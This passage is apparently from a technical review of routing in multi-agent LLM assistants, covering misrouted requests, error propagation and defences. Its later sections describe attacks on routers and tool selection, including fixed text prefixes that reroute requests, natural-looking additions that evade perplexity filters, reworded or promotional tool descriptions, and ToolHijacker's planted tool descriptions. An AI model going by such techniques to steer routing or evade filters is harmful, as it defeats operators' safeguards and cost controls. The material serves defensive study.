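| T-Lens | 52% | 55% | 17% |
| Uncertainty about the generated words | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| Asking the model whether its call is right | 37% | 19% | 35% |

On BFCL, a detector trained on labelled calls stopped 56%, and T-Lens came close without any labels. On MetaTool, where the model has to pick one plugin from several, asking the model about its call worked twice as well as T-Lens but requires an extra model call each time.

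It is less clear whether T-Lens detects applicability itself. When Malagnino and colleagues started from adjective pairs unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy", the method stopped an average of 53.8% of inappropriate calls on BFCL, compared with 56.4% for T-Lens under the same conditions. T-Lens may therefore largely be detecting a general negative judgement. That could still be useful for stopping calls, but it would make the stated reasons harder to trust.

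On BFCL, where about a fifth of all calls were inappropriate, T-Lens stopped 56.4% of inappropriate calls and 6.3% of needed ones, using thresholds set in advance. About 68% of the calls it stopped were inappropriate, but this share would fall if inappropriate calls were rarer. If only 50 of every 1,000 proposed calls were inappropriate, T-Lens would stop about 28 of those and 60 needed ones, so about two-thirds of its interventions would be mistakes. An operator could reduce the harm from these mistakes by asking the customer to confirm a doubtful call instead of cancelling it.

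The threshold also has to be set on requests like those the system will receive. When Malagnino and colleagues set it on requests written by experts and applied it to requests from real users, T-Lens blocked 18.8% of needed calls, almost four times the intended rate.

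## What happens after a request is misrouted

Suppose a bank's assistant works like Ryt Bank's but does not support scheduled payments. A customer types "send Mike RM200 on the first of every month". The classifier gives the payments label a probability of 0.62, just above the 0.6 threshold, so the router makes a false acceptance by sending the message to the payment agent.

The router passes on the message but not the 0.62 score, so the payment agent handles it like any other payment. The agent finds the recipient and the amount in the message and fills in Mike's bank and account number from the customer's contacts. The agent has no field for a date. The request passes the backend's checks. The customer sees "Transfer RM200 to Mike", approves it, and is told that the money has arrived. The bank sends one payment that day and none afterwards.

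Every component after the router worked as its developers intended. The reply doesn't mention the router's uncertainty, and the log shows a completed payment. The customer may not notice the error until the next month, when Mike asks where the money is. The delegated task left out the constraint "on the first of every month". *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures in teams of agents, uses the term "scope distortion" for cases where a delegated task omits, changes or broadens a constraint from the original task.

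A false rejection is easier to notice. If the assistant turned down an ordinary transfer to Mike, the customer would know at once, and the operator could find the mistake by reviewing a sample of rejected messages.

The router can also send a supported request to the wrong specialist. "How much did I pay Mike in March?" belongs with the transaction history agent, but the router might send it to the payment agent because of the word "pay". If the payment agent declines the request and the router tries again, the pipeline can still recover because, unlike with the monthly payment, a suitable specialist exists.

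### From missed requests to wrong actions

Take again the bank assistant whose detector misses 250 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests, and suppose those are one day's requests. If the specialists refuse 40% of the 250, they accept 150. If a fifth of those lead to a change in an account, the bank makes 30 wrong changes a day. The other 120 customers get an answer that is wrong or beside the point. The calculation is

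1,000 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 30.

The 40% in this formula has to be the refusal rate for requests that the detector missed. A developer is more likely to have measured the refusal rate for all out-of-scope requests, by running the specialists on a test set. The two rates are the same only if the specialists' refusals are independent of the detector's misses.

Suppose the specialists refuse 400 of all 1,000 out-of-scope requests, but 375 of those are among the 750 that the detector catches. They refuse only 25 of the 250 missed requests, or 10%. They accept the other 225, which leads to 45 wrong changes a day, even though the measured refusal rate of 40% was correct.

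This kind of overlap is likely, because the payment agent can confuse a monthly payment request with a transfer for the same reasons the router did. Running both on the same language model probably makes the overlap worse. Grote and colleagues found that small classifiers and language models often miss different unknown requests, which is a reason to use a different kind of model for each job.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives a measured example of overlapping checks, although it covers errors in general rather than misrouting. Four agents in sequence extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first agent and placed an automatic check at each of the three handoffs. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, respectively. If the checks were independent, 10.6% of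 the errors would escape all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). In fact 23.1% did, because the second and third checks mostly caught errors that the first had already flagged.

Singh and Pawar instead compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that reached the final report, and attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. But whether an error reaches the report also depends on what the agents do with the figure, since only 60.7% of errors did so even with no checks. The overlap between the checks is therefore a better guide to whether multiplying their miss rates is justified.

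Errors also overlap when several agents receive the same false information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten knowledge and reasoning settings. In one setting, which requires combining facts from several documents, they inserted factual errors into either the input that all agents shared or one agent's input. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. Averaged over the arrangements, a shared error reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input reduced it by about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but shared errors still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

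These errors were false facts rather than routing mistakes, but a router's wrong label resembles a shared error if every later component relies on it. A second agent that reads "payment request: Mike, RM200" is no more likely than the first to notice that the date is missing.

Yu and colleagues also offer an alternative to multiplying fixed rates. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the connections between agents. Their predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for an estimate that ignored the connections.

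### How often routers choose the wrong destination

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) measures misrouting directly in an IBM system that helps engineers monitor computer systems. The system's router first applies keyword rules and consults a language model only if no rule matches. The researchers tested it on 351 requests for four specialists.

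Of these, 289 asked the system to map one product's data fields to another's. Almost all began with "map", so a single rule caught them. Another 30 asked for data queries, but most used phrases such as "Show me", which the rules either sent to the agent that draws charts or failed to match. The language model on its own routed most of the data queries correctly. Its overall accuracy was 94.3%, or about 20 errors. In the deployed system, a matching rule overrode the language model, so the system routed fewer data queries correctly than the model did alone.

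Overall accuracy was misleading because a router that sent every request to the mapping agent would be right 82% of the time, yet its average F1 across the four specialists would be only 0.23, compared with 0.83 for the language model. Siddharth and colleagues recommend keeping rules only for patterns that are almost always right, or giving the rules to the language model as hints. Every request in the test had a suitable specialist, so the results cover requests sent to the wrong specialist but not out-of-scope requests that were wrongly accepted. The same program generated the requests and their labels, and real engineers may phrase requests less regularly.

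*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave keyword routing a harder test, in which a router had to decide whether to call a tool, run code, split a task into parts or simply reason about it. Each of the 26 tasks came with a description and labels called flags. A router that relied on the flags was right in all 16 cases where they matched the task and wrong in all 10 where they were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 26 right. A simple word-frequency method got the 10 difficult cases right but two of the others wrong. Reading the description therefore mattered more than using a language model. The researchers designed the 10 cases to defeat flags, so the 100% error rate is weak evidence of how often such a router would fail on ordinary traffic.

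Choosing a specialist is harder when the information a job requires isn't clear from the request. In *EAIR* (2026), agents review a contract whose most important defect is a clause about where data may be stored. The clause breaks company policy, which only the legal agent can access. The router failed to choose that agent in 149 of 240 trials (62%). When agents had to bid for the work, the general-purpose agent described its abilities more assertively in 12 of 30 trials and less assertively in 7. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about routers that rely on specialists' own descriptions.

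Adding specialists creates more opportunities for error. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests several routing methods as the pool of specialists grows. On human-resources tasks, one method's rate of false delegation rose from 5.1% to 24.7% between the first and third versions of the pool. The method with the lowest overall rate, 5.8%, was worse at finding the right specialist when there was one.

*SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how misrouting affects the work that follows in a shopping assistant at Alibaba. The assistant's router selects a "skill", a set of written instructions for one type of request, including the tools to call. A language model scored replies to 1,000 real customer queries from 0 to 100.

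| Version | Routing F1 | Suitable tool use | Content quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 61.5 | 54.4 | 69.6 |
| Skills, before routing repairs | 65.5 | 46.7 | 76.6 |
| Skills, after routing repairs | 78.0 | 55.3 | 76.5 |

Hu and colleagues found that adding skills made tool use worse until they improved the routing. They explain that without a skill, the model at worst fails to use the best tool, whereas the wrong skill contains instructions to use an unsuitable one. Specialisation can therefore make a routing error more harmful. But routing doesn't explain every change in tool use. For requests that needed special-purpose tools, routing improved by 9.7 points while tool use got 3.5 points worse.

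The content score rose by seven points while tool use fell by almost eight. An operator who judged the assistant by how good its replies looked would have missed the problem.

### How far an error travels

Other studies trace how errors in general move through a pipeline. The rates they report don't apply directly to misrouted requests, but the studies help explain when a later component can correct an earlier mistake.

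*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) used three agents to answer multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40.49% for GPT-4o on exam questions. Barrak traces most of the pipeline's failures to the planner and reports that executors and critics repaired errors at rates between 1.3% and 10.0%.

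These repair rates seem to be shares of all questions, including those with no error to repair. As planner, GPT-4o answered 213 exam questions wrong, but the final accuracy figures imply only about 84 wrong answers at the end. The later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or 61%. With Gemini as planner, wrong answers went from 58 to about 57. The reviewers also got most of the few questions that the strongest model missed wrong, which is another case of errors that are not independent.

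Barrak's executor and critic received the original question, so they could solve it from scratch, but the later agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline received only the previous agent's text. In one example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes the basis for a percentage increase, then part of a paragraph about supply chains, which the reviewer approves. When GPT-4o checked for suspicious claims without the source documents, it caught 72.0% of the altered figures after the first agent and 50.9% after the fourth. A bank's backend is in a similar position when it receives a valid transfer of RM200 with nothing to show that the customer wanted something else.

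Checking and correcting figures at every handoff reduced the share of errors in the final report to 16.2%. With a single check at the end, it was 58.4%, barely better than with no check. The comparison is biased towards the handoff checks, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. Reports with handoff checks also scored lower on quality, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 with the final check, partly because agents sometimes removed a flagged figure without replacing it with the correct one.

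Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and measured how long errors took to cause a visible failure. The typical error began 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure appeared was 67% of the run's length. The cases closest to misrouting were 10 runs in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the real question never reached the agents meant to answer it.

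In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. An agent, tool or check flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next step but kept the underlying false belief. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

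Whether an agent recovers may depend on how visible the fault is. In OrchestraBench's second experiment, one Claude agent worked through a chain of calculations while the researchers introduced faults, with 30 trials of each type. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the calculation itself. It recovered from ambiguous instructions in 30% of trials, and never from corrupted information, conflicting results or a step taken too early. When the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan approval, the agent recovered from tool failures in 70% of trials, from ambiguous instructions in 40%, and never from the other faults.

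Retrying didn't help with the hidden faults, because the agent repeated the step with the same bad information. The average number of affected steps rose from 0.9 in chains of three to 4.7 in chains of seven. This is partly due to the design, since each calculation uses the previous answer. A misrouted request resembles a hidden fault more than a failed tool, because the payment agent gets no error message.

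The agent recovered from 67% of hidden and ambiguous faults when it was given the correct earlier value and permission to fix mistakes. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%, no better than the baseline. Telling a specialist to watch for routing errors may therefore achieve little unless it also has the information to recognise them.

### Limiting the damage

A specialist benefits most from seeing the customer's full original message and a statement of what the specialist does not do. The router can also pass on its confidence and its second choice. The payment agent could then, for example, ask a question whenever the router's confidence was below 0.8, even though the router accepts anything above 0.6. This would catch the monthly payment request, but not a request that the router misclassified with high confidence.

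A specialist also needs a way to refuse requests. Sending a refused request to another specialist helps if the request is supported, but can add false acceptances if it is out of scope. In the bank example, the specialists refuse 100 of the 250 missed requests. If the router sends those 100 to other specialists, which also refuse 40%, they accept 60, raising the total accepted from 150 to 210. If a fifth of those again change an account, there are 42 wrong changes instead of 30. A refusal should therefore trigger a new check of whether the request is in scope before the router tries another specialist.

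Specialists can also refuse wrongly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists cases where an agent concludes that it lacks an ability because one way of using a tool failed. Another approach is to judge specialists by their results. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains a router to redirect a request when a specialist fits the topic but returns results of little relevance. This works for document search but is too late for payments, because the result comes after the money has moved.

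Clarifying questions can catch a problem early. AgentAsk, a module by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), inspects each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It raised accuracy by at most 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to delay and cost. Lin and colleagues based it on 824 execution logs, in which most errors involved missing details, corrupted results or confusion about what a word referred to. Only 6.8% were "capability gaps", where an agent received work that it was not suited to, so the accuracy gains are weak evidence of how well questions would correct misrouting.

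The wording of the question also matters. If the payment agent asks, "Which of Mike's accounts should I use?", the answer would only help it complete the wrong task. The customer learns about the limit if the agent instead says, "I can send RM200 today, but I can't set up monthly payments. Shall I send it once?"

A confirmation step can also miss errors. If customers stopped half of the 30 wrong changes at the confirmation screen, 15 would remain. But a summary built only from the payment agent's fields can't show the missing date, so customers may approve it. Showing the original request beside the proposed action would make the difference easier to spot. Customers who have to confirm everything may stop reading, so it makes sense to save this step for actions that are hard to reverse. In the IBM system, only agents that change data have to ask the user first.

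Undoing an error afterwards is less reliable. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Resetting the bank's payment agent would not recover the RM200 either.

Handing the conversation to a person works only if something has flagged the request. By the same annotations, human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs, while an independent automated judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. These are estimates because the researchers did not rerun the systems with either control. Staff who take over should see the original message, the router's choice and any action already taken, or they may continue the wrong task.

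An assistant can escalate often when a second check takes few resources. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory system whose router decides whether a summary is enough to answer a question or whether to consult the full record. The router wrongly relied on the summary 61 times, which led to wrong answers, and consulted the record unnecessarily 371 times, which mostly just used more resources. At a bank, the equivalent of consulting the record may be a phone call with an employee, so the same ratio of unnecessary checks to missed ones could be too expensive.

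### When the router stops working

A router can also crash or time out before it decides. A system that fails open then lets the request through, and one that fails closed blocks it.

*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that fails open, meaning that a message still goes to the document search if the call to the router fails. The assistant answers questions from more than 30,000 internal documents of the ATLAS experiment, a particle-physics collaboration at CERN. Its router is a language model that sorts each message into one of four groups. Questions about physics or the experiment go to the document search, questions about who holds a certain post get a referral to the official database, and dangerous requests get a refusal. If a message is out of scope or unclear, the assistant explains what it covers or asks for clarification.

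Failing open is a sensible choice for chATLAS. Most users presumably ask about the experiment, and an off-topic question that gets through will at worst produce a poor answer. But the router also screens out dangerous requests, and that protection is lost when it fails. Access control still works because the website checks collaboration membership separately. Only an error in the router call triggers the fallback, so it does not apply when the router runs but wrongly labels a message as a physics question.

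A router outage would be more serious for a bank. If the router went down for 400 requests, about 360 would be supported and 40 out of scope, at the rates used above. Failing closed would turn away all 360 supported requests. Failing open is hardly possible with several specialists, because the pipeline can't choose among them without the router. Sending everything to the payment agent would misroute most of the supported requests as well as the out-of-scope ones. As a compromise, the bank could keep answering general questions from the help pages, block changes to accounts, and direct customers to the app's menus for anything else.

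Software can also fail open by accident. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, and found that an error from a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

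Good records make misrouted requests easier to trace. For every decision, chATLAS stores the router's choice, its confidence, the model and the prompt version. In the IBM system, each agent keeps its own log, so an engineer tracing a misrouted request has to piece together the logs of every agent it reached.

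## How an adversary can steer the router

Most of the error rates reported so far come from requests written by people who were not trying to fool the router. An adversary looks for the router's mistakes and writes requests to cause them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary out-of-scope requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who reworded a rejected request 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but each reply helps the adversary choose the next wording.

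A learned router can act as a security boundary only if it withstands inputs chosen to fool it. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) call such a router a new attack surface in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*.

An adversary can steer the router through the text of a request, which any user can write. In some systems, an adversary can also steer it through the descriptions it uses to choose among tools or specialists, because outside developers write them.

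### Control-plane integrity

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "control plane" for the part of a system, such as a router, that decides which language models process a request. The control plane has integrity if users cannot subvert its decisions through what they write. The designer makes this precise by stating a policy, such as "at most half of all requests go to the expensive model", and an attack succeeds if the adversary's requests break that policy.

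A rerouting attack aims to change which model handles a request, whereas most attacks on language models aim to change the output. It can therefore succeed even when the answer is correct. The adversary may want to raise the operator's costs or get a better model than they paid for. If an application charges 1 cent per request and the strong model costs 3 cents to use directly, a user saves 2 cents on every request they steer to that model. People who want free programming help could misuse a bank's assistant in a similar way.

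Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers from the RouteLLM project. Each router scores how much a request needs the stronger of two models, and sends it there if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that roughly half of ordinary requests went to each model. They then used full knowledge of the router to choose one fixed piece of text, and put it in front of every request. The table shows the share of requests that moved from the weak model to the strong one, averaged over ten such texts per router.

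| Router | Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The addition did not move any request in the other direction, so an adversary could add it to every request without first guessing where the router would send it. Simply asking the router to treat a request as complex did not work well.

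The language models mostly ignored the added text, and it did little harm to their answers. Accuracy on the maths questions rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was better at maths. The router was the weak point, and it has to be small and fast to be worth using.

#### Routers the adversary cannot inspect

An adversary usually doesn't know how a company's router works, but can prepare an attack on a different router and use it on the company's. Shafran and colleagues took the text they added to requests to attack each of four routers and tried it on the other three. In the multiple-choice test, between 16% and 82% of the requests originally sent to the weak model went to the strong model instead, depending on the pair of routers.

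The same additions had varying effects on three commercial services. With Unify, 79% to 91% of weak-model requests moved to the strong model, and the average cost rose by a factor of 1.7. With NotDiamond, only 15% to 21% moved, but it already sent 82% of unmodified requests to the strong model. With OpenRouter, nine of the 40 additions sent every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect. These tests date from around November 2024, so the services may behave differently now.

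### Why filtering unusual text fell short

The additions in the first tests looked like gibberish, so an easy defence may be to flag requests with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. In one test on the maths questions, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones.

Shafran and colleagues then searched for additions with ordinary perplexity, and the same threshold caught none of them in the same test. Across ten additions per router, the filter's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71 on the maths questions and 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance, on the other two benchmarks.

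The filter made the attack less reliable. With the more natural additions, the share of requests rerouted ranged from 51% to 100%, and for the BERT classifier on multiple-choice questions it fell from 100% to 66%. But like other out-of-distribution detectors, a perplexity filter catches text that looks strange, so an adversary can evade it by choosing text that looks normal.

### RerouteGuard

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. An attack can raise cost by moving requests to GPT-4o or lower quality by moving them to Mixtral. To lower quality, an adversary might tamper with other people's requests before they reach the router. Rerouting can also send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards.

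The table gives the share of maths questions that the attacks moved. Some adversaries could see the router's scores and others could not.

| Router | Raise cost, scores visible | Lower quality, scores visible | Raise cost, scores hidden | Lower quality, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 89.6% | 71.4% | 79.4% | 17.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 62.8% | 77.4% |
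| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 90.4% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 29.8% |

Raising cost was easier in seven of the eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text tends to make a request look more complex, which hinders an adversary who wants it to look simple. On multiple-choice questions, one attack meant to send requests to the weak model instead reduced that model's share from 50% to 32.5%.

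An attack that lowers quality could still do a lot of damage. Against the matrix-factorisation router, it cut the system's accuracy on the maths questions from 38% to about 15%.

Hiding the scores reduced most of the success rates, but the rates in the last two columns may be higher than an outsider could achieve, because the researchers used the four routers under test to choose sample questions for those attacks. An outsider would have to use other routers and hope that they behaved similarly.

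#### The detector

RerouteGuard is a small filter in front of the router. It pairs each new request with four ordinary ones, and a trained network judges whether the two requests in a pair are of the same kind. If at least three of the four comparisons suggest an attack, the filter blocks the request. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

The filter detected the known attacks with above 99% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. On a separate set of 11,421 genuinely complex questions, the filter wrongly flagged about 4%. Such questions most need the strong model, so blocking them defeats part of the router's purpose.

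Precision would also be low if attacks were rare. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were attacks, and a filter caught them all but wrongly flagged 2.5% of the rest, only about 4% of the flagged requests would be attacks. An operator could limit the harm from false alarms by sending flagged requests to a default model or a slower check instead of blocking them.

The other defences in the comparison did worse. A perplexity filter caught none of the attacks that used readable text. A general-purpose filter for malicious prompts caught most attacks but also flagged nearly all the normal requests. With a majority vote among the four routers, the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Combining detectors may therefore help less against an adversary than against ordinary requests. The four RouteLLM routers use similar preference data, which may be why the same addition worked against all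 of them.

#### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to RerouteGuard. Those who could see only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded. Those with full access to both succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without a detector.

That is a substantial reduction, but a success rate near 30% is enough for an adversary who needs to get through only once. The zero for score-only attackers is also less reassuring than it looks, because their method penalised additions that looked suspicious on their own, whereas the detector judged the addition together with the request. The researchers also tried only one balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector. The perplexity filter had looked nearly as strong as the detector before someone designed an attack to evade it.

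### From difficulty to scope

These routers estimate how capable a model needs to be, not whether a request is in scope, and either model can at least attempt an answer. Applying the results to scope detection therefore requires some care.

The same basic mechanism applies to scope detectors, which, like these routers, often turn a request into a learned score and compare it with a threshold. An adversary who can push the score across the threshold controls the decision, whatever the score is supposed to measure.

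Learned scores also tend to respond to features that only correlate with the intended property. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave routers questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. Three RouteLLM routers still sent 92% to 100% of simple coding questions and 98% to 100% of simple arithmetic questions to the strong model, compared with 20% to 55% of writing tasks. The routers were meant to measure difficulty but largely responded to subject matter, which makes them more like intent classifiers than their purpose suggests.

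An attack's success also depends on how far it has to move the score. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack rerouted 89.6% of the weak-model requests while raising the router's average score by only 1.6 percentage points. The threshold was the median score, so many requests must have been just below it. In a scope detector, near out-of-scope requests are likely to be close to the threshold. A request for an unsupported kind of payment might need only a small change in score, while a request for a recipe might need a much larger one.

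Strange text made requests look more difficult, which was what the adversary wanted, but it may not help against an out-of-scope detector. If the detector measures distance from known examples, the same text would probably make a request look less like any supported intent. False rejections might therefore be easier to cause than false acceptances, but they are of no use to someone attacking with their own requests. To cause a false acceptance, the adversary would have to make the request resemble a particular supported task. A plain softmax detector may be easier to fool, since it can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

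A successful attack on a scope detector may also gain the adversary less than one on a difficulty router, where sending a maths question to the strong model gets them a better answer. If a scope detector accepts a loan request and the router sends it to the payment agent, the bank still has no tool for arranging a loan. The adversary gains most when the specialist can do more than the operator permits, such as a general language model that can write code or an agent that can read other customers' records.

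#### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Few studies seem to have attacked text-based scope detectors directly. OffTopicEval comes fairly close. It uses a language model to disguise exam questions as requests that suit each agent's role, but it doesn't search for weaknesses in a particular detector.

There is more work on images. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports attacks that alter images from outside a classifier's known categories. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image "cat" with a confidence of 1.00. Out-of-distribution detectors largely failed to detect these images.

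*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) separates attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier behind it. If someone slightly alters a picture of a known category so that the classifier gets it wrong, the picture still belongs to that category, so the detector should accept it. In tests, detectors accepted most of these pictures. The equivalent for a bank's assistant would be a supported request worded so that it reaches the wrong specialist. A scope detector should accept that request, so it offers no protection against this kind of misrouting.

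*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) criticises common comparisons of detectors for leaving out out-of-distribution inputs that someone has altered to evade detection. It defines a robust detector as one that still recognises these inputs.

For text, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021) adapted an attack method in *OutFlip* to generate out-of-scope training examples from supported requests alone. They found that these examples significantly improved detection. This suggests that attack methods work on intent classifiers, but better detection of ordinary out-of-scope requests doesn't show that the detector would resist an adversary.

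### Descriptions that tools supply about themselves

An adversary may be able to steer the router without writing any requests. The orchestrator in EREBOTS chooses specialists by reading their agent cards, and many agents similarly choose tools by reading their descriptions. If outside developers write these cards or descriptions, they can influence where other people's requests go.

Voice assistants had an early version of this problem, known as skill squatting. An adversary published a voice app, or "skill", whose name sounded like a legitimate skill's name. When the assistant misheard a user, it could open the adversary's skill instead.

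The wording of a tool's name and description can persuade a language model to choose it. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave agents sets of five real tools that could all do the same job, such as looking up the weather, so each tool should have been chosen about 20% of the time. They used an automated method to reword one tool's name and description without changing what the tool did, and compared this with adding a fixed sales pitch to the description. They also tested a defence in which the agent's model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language. The table shows how often the agents chose the promoted tool.

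| Agent's model | Reworded | Reworded, with defence | Reworded by an attacker who knew of the defence | Sales pitch | Sales pitch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
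| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

The crude sales pitch beat the automated method on every model except DeepSeek, but rewriting the tool descriptions in neutral language removed most of its advantage. The automated method held up better against this defence, especially when the attacker could test against it. One reason may be that the defence left the tools' names unchanged. In a separate test, two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names had very different selection rates.

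*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a more aggressive attack called ToolHijacker, which plants a malicious tool description in the collection an agent searches. On the MetaTool benchmark, it made GPT-4o choose the planted tool 96.43% of the time, even though the attacker had prepared the attack with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. Two defences against injected instructions, StruQ and SecAlign, failed to stop it. One version of the attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time with StruQ in place.

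#### Praise for tools that cannot do the job

Because all the tools in Sneh and colleagues' test were suitable, choosing the promoted one was unfair to competitors but harmless to the user. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) also included some tools that could not do the job. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each had to choose between two listings. Adding several kinds of praise but no factual claims to a listing raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

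Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. These errors were most common when the comparison took some work. For a task with a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it.

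This resembles the difference between far and near out-of-scope requests. The models resisted persuasion when the mismatch was obvious but could be persuaded when it was less obvious. Wang did not originally plan to separate the kinds of limit, and the numeric cases come from only a few applications, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

Even when the listings were identical, both models chose the first one about 72 percentage points more often. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second instead. An adversary who could influence the order of the list might therefore be able to steer the router without changing the wording.

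A bank that writes all its specialists' descriptions is much less exposed than an open marketplace, but it becomes exposed when it connects tools from outside suppliers. Its own teams may also oversell their specialists without hostile intent, which would affect routing in much the same way.

### Defences

#### Permissions outside the router

The most dependable defence is to ensure that fooling the router grants no extra authority. A bank's backend can check who the customer is, which accounts they may use and how much they may transfer, no matter which specialist sends the instruction. If an adversary gets a request to the payment agent, the agent can still do only what that customer is allowed to do. Ahmed's argument for enforcing access rules outside the language model applies equally to the router.

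When a request must go to a particular model, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a fixed rule rather than a penalty in the router's training, because the savings from a cheaper model can outweigh the penalty. In their example, a cheap model costs $0.0006 per request and falls just short of the required quality, while an adequate model costs $0.015. A penalty of 2 per unit of missing quality raises the cheap model's total to only $0.0026, so the router still chooses it.

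A fixed rule can fail too if it depends on a learned classifier to recognise the requests it covers, because an adversary can attack that classifier instead. It is safer to attach the rule to an action that software can identify exactly, such as a transfer above a set amount.

Permissions solve only part of the scope problem. They can stop an agent from opening someone else's account but not from writing tax advice, which requires no access to anything. They also wouldn't have stopped the payment to Mike that was made once instead of monthly, because the customer was entitled to make it.

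#### Equal safeguards behind every route

If one specialist has weaker checks than the others, the router has to keep dangerous requests away from it. Kassem and colleagues found that routers can fail to do this even when nobody is attacking them. Given a set of harmful requests, three open-source routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% to the strong model, which had much better safeguards. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent 10% and 69.3%. A router optimised for cost won't necessarily treat a harmful request as difficult.

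The remedy is for every model and specialist to apply the same minimum checks. To check scope, each specialist needs the bank's list of unsupported and forbidden tasks as well as its own instructions.

#### Vetted descriptions

Wang recommends that registries, the directories where agents find tools, list capabilities and limits in structured fields, keep sales language away from the agent, and vary the order of the listings. Nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time when the numeric limits appeared in fields with no sales language, up from 49%. It did so 75% of the time with the same fields but the sales language left in. For mini, only removing the sales language helped.

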